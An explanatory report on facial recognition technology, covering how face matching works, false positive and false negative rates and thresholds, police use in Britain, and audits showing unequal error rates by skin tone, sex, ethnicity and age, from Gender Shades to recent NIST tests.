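# Facial recognition: unequal accuracy across demographic groups and the harm done by its use

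## How does facial recognition work, and what can go wrong?

Facial recognition, or face matching, is software that compares two images of faces and scores how likely they are to show the same person. Researchers began work on it in the 1960s, when an operator had to mark the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the hairline by hand before a computer could compare the distances between them. Today phones use it to unlock, airport gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify strangers. Many of these systems have made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and researchers have measured the differences by skin tone, ethnicity, sex and age. The harm a mistake does depends on whose photographs the police hold, where they place cameras, and what an officer does when the software reports a match.

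### From a photograph to a match

The software first finds a face in the image, then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. In early systems, these numbers were measured distances. In current ones, a neural network trained on large collections of face photographs produces the numbers, and few of them correspond to anything a person could point to. The software then compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Whoever runs the system sets a match threshold, and the software reports only the pairs that score above it.

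Things can go wrong at each stage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. In some test photographs, a small second face in the background led the software to the wrong person. The software could not extract a template from one selfie. The volunteers included identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their faces scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. The score measures resemblance, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that both pictures show the same person.

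Facial analysis software guesses an attribute such as gender or age from a face, without identifying the person. Grother, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from facial recognition, which concerns who is in an image. People often confuse the two, partly because the 2018 audit that set off much of the public debate tested software that guessed gender. A company's error rate for guessing gender doesn't indicate how often its face matching software picks out the wrong person.

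Face matching comes in two forms. One-to-one matching, or verification, checks a face against a single stored image, as a phone does. One-to-many matching, or identification, searches a database for a face. The same error can matter much more in one form than in the other. In NIST's 2019 summary of its tests, Grother said that a phone's failure to recognise its owner is "merely an inconvenience" that a second try usually fixes, but that a wrong match in a one-to-many search puts somebody on a list for further scrutiny.

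### How police use it

Police searches are one-to-many, and British forces run them in three ways. The government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes each.

Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event to help identify an unknown person in a picture from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares this picture, called the probe image, with the reference database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. A trained operator decides whether any face on the list matches and passes a possible match to the investigating officer. Every police force in England and Wales runs these searches. POST reports 252,798 such searches in 2024 and more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database.

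In live facial recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost scans everyone who walks past. The software compares each face with a watchlist, a smaller set of people police want to find on that occasion. If a score passes the threshold, a nearby officer receives an alert with the two pictures, compares them and decides whether to approach. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, and by March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces there were using live facial recognition.

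In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone they have already stopped or met, then searches for a match, usually because the person cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and London's Metropolitan Police has been trialling it.

### Two errors and two rates

A false positive is a reported match between images of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Testers measure these two errors on separate sets of searches.

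Suppose police run 1,000 searches. In 100 of them, the person in the probe image is in the database, and the software returns the right person in 90 of those. Its true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 90%, and the other ten searches are false negatives. In the remaining 900 searches, the person is not in the database, but the software returns a match in nine of them. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 9 out of 900, or 1%.

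The software gave the right result in 981 of the 1,000 searches, so its overall accuracy was 98.1%. But software that never reported a match would score 90% on the same test and be useless. If the original software scanned 100,000 people on a shopping street, ten of them on the watchlist, it would find nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people. Its overall accuracy would rise to 99%, but about 99 in every 100 alerts would point to the wrong person. The TPIR and FPIR would be the same as before, and the results would differ only because a much smaller share of the crowd is on the watchlist.

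Live systems in real use have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) far below 1%, but the error rate still depends on what the errors are divided by. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and puts the rate of false positives at 0.0003%. Ten wrong alerts out of 2,077 is about 0.5%, so about one alert in 200 was false. To get 0.0003%, the same ten must be divided by all the faces scanned, about three million, which gives a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because nobody knows which passers-by were wanted.

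To measure how often live facial recognition recognises people on a watchlist, a tester needs volunteers whose identities are known. The National Physical Laboratory sent 401 volunteers past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, and has since run the video through other companies' software. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Corsight software recognised volunteers on the watchlist in 89% of their walks past the camera, at a threshold that some police deployments have used.

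In retrospective searches, FPIR can greatly understate how many innocent people an operator looks at. It counts searches, so a search that returns forty wrong faces adds no more to the rate than a search that returns one. A search also counts as a success if the right person is on the candidate list, no matter who else is on it.

### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

Two photographs of the same person sometimes look quite different, and photographs of two strangers sometimes look very alike. The similarity scores for true and false pairs therefore overlap, so any threshold will reject some true matches or accept some false ones. The National Physical Laboratory measured these errors in the Cognitec software by searching a database of about 180,000 images 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who were not.

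| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False matches per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts the misses from 81 to 10, which raises the TPIR from about 92% to 99%. But the FPIR is then 2.7%, or 27 false matches in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. Below 0.80 the trade-off is much worse, because avoiding eight more misses adds about 300 false matches. With no threshold, the right face ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software also returns a full list of wrong faces whenever the person is not in the database.

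These figures come from fairly good photographs, and accuracy is usually lower with blurred CCTV stills. A threshold also cannot be carried over from one product to another. Cognitec's scores run up to 1, whereas the Corsight threshold in the live test was 55. Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully resisted a version that gave them fewer potential suspects.

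The size of the database matters too. Let the false match rate (FMR) be the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* treats a search of N stored faces as N separate comparisons, each of which has to stay below the threshold if the search is to return nobody:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When the FMR is very small, this is roughly N × FMR. With an FMR of one in a million, a search returns a false match about 0.2% of the time against 1,800 faces and about 16% of the time against 180,000. Most one-to-many software works this way, although NIST notes that a significant minority adjusts its scores so that the FPIR hardly changes as the database grows.

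Some official figures rely on the same reasoning. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight software on a watchlist of 180,000 and found a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17%. It divided that rate by ten to predict one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a watchlist of 18,000. The estimate is sensible but uncertain, because it is based on seven false alerts involving three volunteers.

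### Who bears each error

In a retrospective search, a false positive puts at risk an innocent person in the database whose custody photograph resembles the suspect. That person can become a potential suspect without having been near the crime or the camera. The unknown person in the probe image is not directly harmed, and may even benefit if police pursue somebody else. This complicates the reading of test results, because the National Physical Laboratory sorts its false positive rates by the ethnicity and sex of the person in the probe image, while the candidates would bear the consequences. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, but some do not.

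When a live scan produces a false positive, an officer may stop and question the passer-by. The error can also affect the person on the watchlist without their knowledge, because the system has wrongly logged them at that spot. In an operator-initiated search, the person being photographed may be wrongly linked to a stranger's name and police record while talking to an officer.

False negatives are harder to see because nothing happens. A suspect stays unidentified, which harms the victim and anyone the suspect hurts later. A missing child walks past a camera without triggering an alert. When an officer's phone search fails, the person may have to go to a police station to be identified, a trip the app is meant to prevent. The National Physical Laboratory considers that, in live use, a false alert is generally more serious for the person concerned than a missed match.

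### How testers sort people into groups

To learn whether a system makes more errors for some demographic groups than others, a tester first has to decide who belongs to which group. Testers do this in several ways, which measure different things.

The National Physical Laboratory asked volunteers to define their own ethnicity using the Metropolitan Police's codes, then compared results for Asian, Black and White volunteers. It did not report separate results for the 24 who described themselves as mixed or other. "Asian" in these codes includes people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, so a British result for Asian faces does not carry over to a study of East Asian faces.

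NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 18.27 million photographs from US government files. Only the police mugshots came with a race label, so for the rest, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race. It kept to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to race, because it would be a poor guide in places like London or New York.

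Audits can compare people by skin tone instead of race, because skin tone is a physical property and racial categories shift with time and place. But skin tone is hard to measure. Many audits have used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for white patients. It had four types, defined by how skin burns and tans, until a revision in 1988 added two for darker skin. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) gave 345 Black and White volunteers the standard questionnaire and measured their faces with a colormeter made for skin. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while race alone accounted for 72%.

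Most audits had people judge skin type from photographs instead of using the questionnaire, but photographs are unreliable for this. Howard and colleagues found that the apparent lightness of one person's face varied across pictures by an average of nearly 40 points, while the average gap between the Black and White volunteers was 13 points.

The newer Monk scale has ten colour swatches and covers dark skin better, but people still have to judge the match by eye. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, asked 1,523 people to rate photographs of eight individuals whose skin they had measured. Raters of every ethnic group placed the Black subjects about two steps darker than White subjects with equally light skin. The study used only eight faces. The researchers were also promoting their own scale, but the bias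 was just as large on that one.

Even a perfect measurement of skin tone would not capture everything that affects face-matching software. The software also responds to face shape, which, as *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) points out, varies between groups and between individuals independently of skin colour.

A poor label can also lead a tester to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated match scores that depended on age, gender and skin lightness, but not on race. They then ran the usual statistical analysis to see which factors it would select. When they used lightness readings from the colormeter, the analysis selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. When they used lightness estimated from photographs taken with various cameras on various days, it selected race in nearly every run and lightness in only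 29%. An engineer who trusted the second analysis would look for a racial difference in the software instead of a fault in how it handled light and dark skin.

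## What did the first audits of skin tone and gender find?

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini worked on an art installation that let people control coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. According to MIT News, its commercial face-tracking software seemed biased, and this chance discovery led Buolamwini to test such products systematically. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often three companies' facial analysis software misclassified people's gender. The error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin and never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. These figures describe software from 2017 and don't show how current products perform.

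### Who was in the older test sets

Researchers compare face software on benchmarks, standard sets of photographs with known answers. If a benchmark contains few people from some group, errors on that group hardly affect the score. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known set of celebrity photographs, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One face-matching system's developers reported 97.35% accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or gender.

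Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer benchmarks. They gave each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The first, IJB-A, came out in 2015, and its makers aimed to collect faces from many parts of the world. Of its 500 public figures, 79.6% had lighter skin. The second, Adience, was a 2014 benchmark for guessing age and gender. Of the 2,194 people in it whose photographs were clear enough to label, 86.2% had lighter skin.

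Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people. Software that got all 22 wrong and everybody else right would still have scored 95.6%.

### The parliamentarians' portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and people in the African and Nordic countries tend to be towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Members of parliament are also public figures, and their portraits have few copyright restrictions. The benchmark was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

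Three people, including the two researchers, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Skin type is hard to judge from a photograph, as the later colormeter studies showed. But the researchers merged the six skin types into two groups, so a label that was off by one type usually still put the portrait in the right group. Their choice of countries also reduced the number of people near the dividing line.

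In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face-matching systems developed in Western and Asian countries tended to work better on people from their own region. Every classifier answered either "male" or "female", so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

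| Share given the wrong gender, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Women with darker skin appeared in about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the system. A breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of people with darker skin, but that included almost none of the men and more than a third of the women.

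The Face++ results also show that skin tone can't be the whole explanation. Face++ made more errors on women than on men in both skin groups, though the difference was far larger among people with darker skin. A classifier that leans towards answering "male" will get nearly all men right and many women wrong. Each company set the threshold between the two answers, and Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the fact that customers could not change it.

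Differences in the photographs could also have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose. So the researchers looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker skin. The error rates for women with darker skin were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the systems made a mistake on a woman with lighter skin, although there were only about 27 of them. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't account for most of the gap.

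Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might accompany face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues later investigated the cause and found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted whether a classifier would get a person's gender right, according to *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019). The features that best predicted gender were around the lips, eyes and cheeks, which raised the possibility that the software relied partly on make-up.

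### What changed after the audit named the companies

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the companies' software. They added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to the first audit.

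| Share of darker-skinned women given the wrong gender | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved most on the group on which they had done worst. Their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so narrowing the gap did not require more mistakes overall. IBM released its new version 66 days after the audit, and the other two took about six months. The test used the same portraits, so the photographs must already have contained enough information for the more accurate results.

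Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on men with lighter skin. But Amazon's error rate for women with darker skin was close to the initial rates of IBM and Face++ for that group.

The publicity plausibly caused the improvement, since both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested those two in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies could also have rebuilt the benchmark from its published description and tuned their software to it, in which case the gains would be smaller on other faces. The audit also left out faces that the software failed to detect, so it would not have measured the kind of problem that Buolamwini first noticed.

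IBM published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, compared with the 17.0% the auditors found. IBM counted only the answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. The original audit had shown that IBM's confidence scores were lowest for women with darker skin, so this cutoff probably removed many of the hardest cases.

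Microsoft, IBM and Kairos all stressed the importance of broader training data. IBM tried to collect it using Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face dataset, which started a separate debate about whether wider inclusion is a benefit.

### Should software guess gender at all?

Both audits counted an answer as correct if it agreed with a label of "male" or "female" assigned by someone other than the person pictured. Scheuerman and colleagues instead used labels people had chosen for themselves. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and ran them through classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

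On average, the classifiers correctly classified 98.3% of the people who used the tag for women, 97.6% of those who used the tag for men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Amazon had the lowest score for trans men, at 61.7%. It classified one shirtless trans man with visible scars from chest surgery as female, while the other three services classified him as male.

The remaining three tags were for people who described themselves as agender, genderqueer or non-binary. The researchers set accuracy for these groups at 0% without counting results, because every classifier had only two possible answers.

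The hashtags are an imperfect guide for two reasons, neither of which affects the 0% figure. Some of the people who used the tag for men were probably trans men, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. People who say they are trans in a public Instagram post may also look different from trans people who don't.

More varied training photographs might raise accuracy for trans men, but they can't make a classifier give an answer that isn't among its options. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that adding categories would not solve the problem either, because a photograph shows how people look, not how they understand their own gender. Software that could identify trans people might also help a hostile government find them.

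The researchers advise companies to ask what a gender label is for and to consider dropping it. They would prefer labels for visible features, such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). A cosmetics company, for example, would learn more from knowing who wears make-up than from guessing their gender, and it would reach customers of every gender.

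One objection is that nobody can measure unequal treatment of women without knowing who the women are. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using self-reported gender where a system needs it. That answers most of the objection, because the gender labels an auditor needs don't have to come from software. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature in its face service.

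### Do these results apply to police searches?

Amazon's main objection to the follow-up audit was that it tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Matt Wood, who ran the company's artificial intelligence business, wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the two used different technology and training data, so measuring one to judge the other was "ill-advised". He added that the researchers had used an outdated version. Amazon had tested a newer one on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how well it guessed gender, although the post gave no error rates.

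The objection is right about what the audits measured. They used no reference database and compared no pairs of photographs, so nobody can calculate an FPIR or a TPIR from their results.

Buolamwini and Gebru raised police searches as a reason for concern, but they listed identification among the tasks that still needed testing. Much of the public heard a stronger claim. The New York Times reported the study under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

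Some of the study does bear on face matching. Labeled Faces in the Wild and IJB-A were benchmarks for face matching, so a high score on either was little evidence of how well a system could identify women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru also cite more direct evidence from a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues, which found that face-matching systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

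The gender audits also gave researchers a reason to suspect similar problems in face matching. At least 25 prominent AI researchers, including a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling its software to police, as Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. They answered Wood's objection by saying that bias in one system "is cause for concern" in the other, according to Make Tech Easier. This is a good argument for testing face matching, but it doesn't replace the testing itself. NIST's 2019 tests of face matching did find unequal error rates.

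Wood did report one Amazon test of face matching, in which Rekognition compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million images and returned no false positives at a threshold of 99%. But the post did not include the number of true matches the software missed at that setting. A threshold high enough to rule out false matches usually excludes some true ones too, as it did with the Cognitec software.

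### The test on members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had already tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, in July 2018. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes how the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the House and Senate. The ACLU used the software's default settings and paid $12.33 for the test. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested.

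That gives an FPIR of 5.2%. The software made about 13.4 million comparisons between faces, so even with this many members affected, only about one comparison in 480,000 produced a false match.

Nearly 40% of the members with false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour therefore had a false match, compared with one in 25 of the others. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the test can't distinguish between two possible causes. Rekognition may have been worse at telling people of colour apart, or the arrest photographs may have included a larger share of people of colour than Congress did, which would have given those members more potential lookalikes. Snow's article does not give the racial make-up of the database.

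Amazon objected to the match threshold, which was the default of 80%. A spokesperson said this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and for social media, but not for identifying people. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that the spokesperson advised police to use at least 95%, while Wood recommended 99% in a blog post. Amazon also repeated the test with a larger set of photographs and said misidentifications fell to zero.

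In the blog post, published the day after the ACLU's article, Wood said an 80% confidence threshold was suitable for many general uses but "not the right setting for public safety use cases" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018).

Both results can be right, because the ACLU tested the software with its default settings and Amazon tested it with the settings it recommends. Which result mattered more for the public depended on which threshold police used. Amazon recommended 99% but did not require it, and later said that a police force using a lower threshold was not misusing the product.

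The Congress test was closer to a police search than the gender audits were, because it involved one-to-many matching against arrest photographs. It still differed from police work because the ACLU searched with good public portraits instead of blurred CCTV stills, no investigator reviewed the matches, and the members of Congress pictured were not suspects. The test also did not measure how often Rekognition would have found a member who was in the database.

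### The companies withdraw from police sales

In June 2020, during the protests against racism and police violence in the United States, three of the audited companies announced limits on sales to police. IBM shut down the service the auditors had tested and said it was leaving the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let US police use its facial recognition products until a federal law regulated them.

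These commitments were voluntary and differed in scope. In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause until further notice. Microsoft later wrote its restriction into the terms of its face service, which barred use by or for US police departments but allowed other approved customers. IBM's promise covered "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023, the company won a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching for police and immigration officials.

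Police continued to use the technology after the withdrawals because many forces bought it from other suppliers. Neither gender audit examined Cognitec or Corsight, whose software the National Physical Laboratory has tested for British police.

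## Are face-matching errors still unequal, and why?

Face-matching errors are still unequal in most of the software that NIST has tested. Many algorithms return far more false positives for people from Africa and Asia than for people from Eastern Europe, and more for women than for men. The gaps in false negatives are much smaller. A few search algorithms have cut the false positive gap to a factor of three or less. But some police forces use old software, and NIST measures these gaps on much better photographs than a typical CCTV still.

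### What NIST found in 2019

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. An algorithm here is the matching program at the core of a facial recognition product. The test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers arriving at the border. The first three collections mostly met official standards for portraits, but the border pictures did not, because of time pressure and the conditions there.

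False positive rates varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of three.

In one-to-one matching of the immigration portraits, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Rates for South Asians and Central Americans were in between. On mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African American and Asian people. With most algorithms, women had two to five times the false positive rate of men. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

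Some algorithms built in China were exceptions to this pattern. They gave few false positives on East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than on white faces.

False negatives depended more on the algorithm and the photographs. Some algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of true matches, while others missed more than 10%. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, and Asian and American Indian people had the highest. On border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others. So the same software, run on the same photographs, can produce more false positives for Black people than for other groups but not more false negatives.

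Grother and colleagues tested one-to-many matching with mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. In one test, they searched for Black and white men in a database that held 800,000 of each. The false positive gaps found in one-to-one matching usually also appeared in searches. With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate was about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men. Black men usually had slightly fewer false negatives than white men. But search algorithms from six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks) had no detectable difference in false positives.

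### How much does a hundredfold difference matter?

A hundred times a tiny number can still be tiny. If a phone would unlock for one stranger in a million, a rate 100 times higher is one stranger in 10,000, and the owner will probably never notice. In a police search, though, small rates add up with every face in the database. NIST (2022) extends the rule that the FPIR is roughly N × FMR to a database made up of several groups. For people from group i:

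FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database. FMRᵢⱼ is the chance that comparing one person from group i with one person from group j gives a false match.

In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives an invented example. A database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and false matches occur only between people of the same group. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for the smaller group and 1 in 10 million for the larger one. If police run 1,000 searches for people from each group, none of whom are in the database, they should expect about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger.

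The smaller group makes up only a fifth of the database but gets 25 times as many false matches. In a one-to-one system, both groups would have error rates of 0.001% or less, and few people would call either rate a problem.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

NIST now tests new algorithms as companies submit them. In its one-to-one test, described in *FRTE Demographics*, each comparison uses high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 gives a false match overall. The one-to-one figures below are from March 2025, as reported in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists.

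NIST also runs a separate test of searches, described in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The test uses 858,098 visa-style portraits to search border pictures of about 350,000 people. It divides people into eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. The last three rows are examples that NIST picked from the results.

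| Test | Group with more false positives | Comparison group | Times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, most accurate algorithm | West African women over 65 (about 1 in 50) | East European men aged 35 to 50 (about 1 in 15,000) | 358 |
| One-to-one, average of the ten most accurate | West Africans | East Europeans | 23 |
| One-to-one, average of the ten most accurate | Women | Men | 4.6 |
| One-to-one, average of the ten most accurate | People over 65 | People aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |
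| Search, largest gap among the examples | East Asian women | East European women | about 200 |
| Search, middle example | West African women | East European women | about 19 |
| Search, smallest gap among the examples | All other groups | East European women | at most 3 |

Across both sexes and all ages, the most accurate algorithm in the one-to-one test had a false positive rate about 17 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans. The gap reached 358 times only when the comparison separated people by sex and age as well as region. An algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 had a similar range. Grother gives its false match rate as about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

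In the search test, NIST sets each threshold so that about one search in 500 for East European women returns a false match. At 200 times that rate, about 40% of searches for East Asian women would return one.

Part of that gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. With more than three times as many potential lookalikes, East Asian women would have had more false matches even if the software were equally accurate for both groups. West African women would have had fewer, because the database held only 10,675 of them. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the two gaps become much more similar when measured per comparison, at about 60 times for East Asian women instead of 200, and about 50 times for West African women instead of 19.

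The best search results come from a few companies and are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm was among the top performers in NIST's search test, and described its false positive results as in the "top tier" for fairness.

### How reliable are the largest gaps?

Some of the most extreme ratios are probably too high. Few people belong to a group as narrow as West African women over 65, so the estimate for that group is uncertain, and dividing it by another uncertain estimate adds to the uncertainty. Clerical errors also matter, because if a government file holds one person under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false positive. These errors may be more common in some countries' files than in others.

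*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a 2020 paper by Parker for the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, cites an example from the 2019 study. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The main ethnic groups in the two countries are closely related, so differences in facial features are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap. Labelling errors or differences in how officials took the photographs are more likely explanations.

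Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told FAS that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. That is far below anything in NIST's one-to-one averages, but it is a company's own estimate, given in conversation, with no published test that outsiders could check. Errors in the files could explain an odd result for Somalia, but they poorly explain gaps that appear across many countries, in mugshots as well as immigration portraits, and that shrink for East Asians when the developer is Chinese.

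False negatives have become rare with good photographs. In early 2025, the best algorithm missed about one true match in 2,000 when searching 1.6 million mugshots, at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match (an FPIR of 0.3%). The main remaining gap is by age, because young faces change quickly. Grother reports results for a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, whose software many US police forces use. When the database picture showed someone in their early teens and the search picture was ten years newer, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It did best on people aged 30 to 60.

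### Is the training data to blame?

A neural network learns from examples to tell faces apart. If it is trained on few faces from some group, it may learn features that separate that group from other people but do little to separate its members from one another. Photos of two different people from the group then get high similarity scores.

The Chinese algorithms are the best evidence for this explanation. A 2011 study had already found that Western algorithms were more accurate on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. The likely reason is that developers train on faces from their own region. But Grother and colleagues never saw the training data, which companies rarely disclose, so they used the developer's country as a proxy. They acknowledged that some other part of the development process might be responsible.

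A shortage of faces from some groups in the training data doesn't fully explain the accuracy gaps, because training on equal numbers from each group doesn't eliminate them. FAS cites experiments in which networks trained on balanced data still did better on some races than others, and better on one sex than the other. In some experiments, less balanced data gave fairer results.

One possible reason is that the data were not really balanced. A training set called BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture. Another problem, as Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, is that people with the same ethnic label vary a great deal. They used software to score how strongly each photograph resembled each of four ethnic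 categories, then averaged the scores for each person and each group. They then repeatedly found the group with the lowest average and removed the person in it who fitted the label least well.

Neto and colleagues trained more than 65 models and removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people from the training data. Their method produced fairer models, on two measures, than removing the same number of people at random. Some of these models were also as accurate as models trained on all the data. The method works in research models, but it depends on software that guesses ethnicity from a face, which may have its own biases. The method also keeps the people who look most typical of a category, which could leave mixed-race people worse represented.

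### Lighting and cameras

Poor photography mostly causes false negatives. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so an underexposed picture can lose the detail in a dark face while a pale one remains clear. Too much light can instead wash out the detail in a pale face. A camera at a fixed height also photographs very tall and very short people from an angle, which makes them harder to match with a portrait taken straight on.

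The 2019 results fit this explanation. Police take mugshots with equipment meant to give good pictures of people of every race, and Black people had the lowest miss rates in those pictures. In the border pictures, miss rates were higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, among others. When the researchers compared two good portraits, miss rates were so low that the researchers could hardly measure any gap. However, the mugshots and border pictures aren't directly comparable, because they show different people and the time between photographs also affects the miss rate. Grother and colleagues did not test the effect of skin tone itself.

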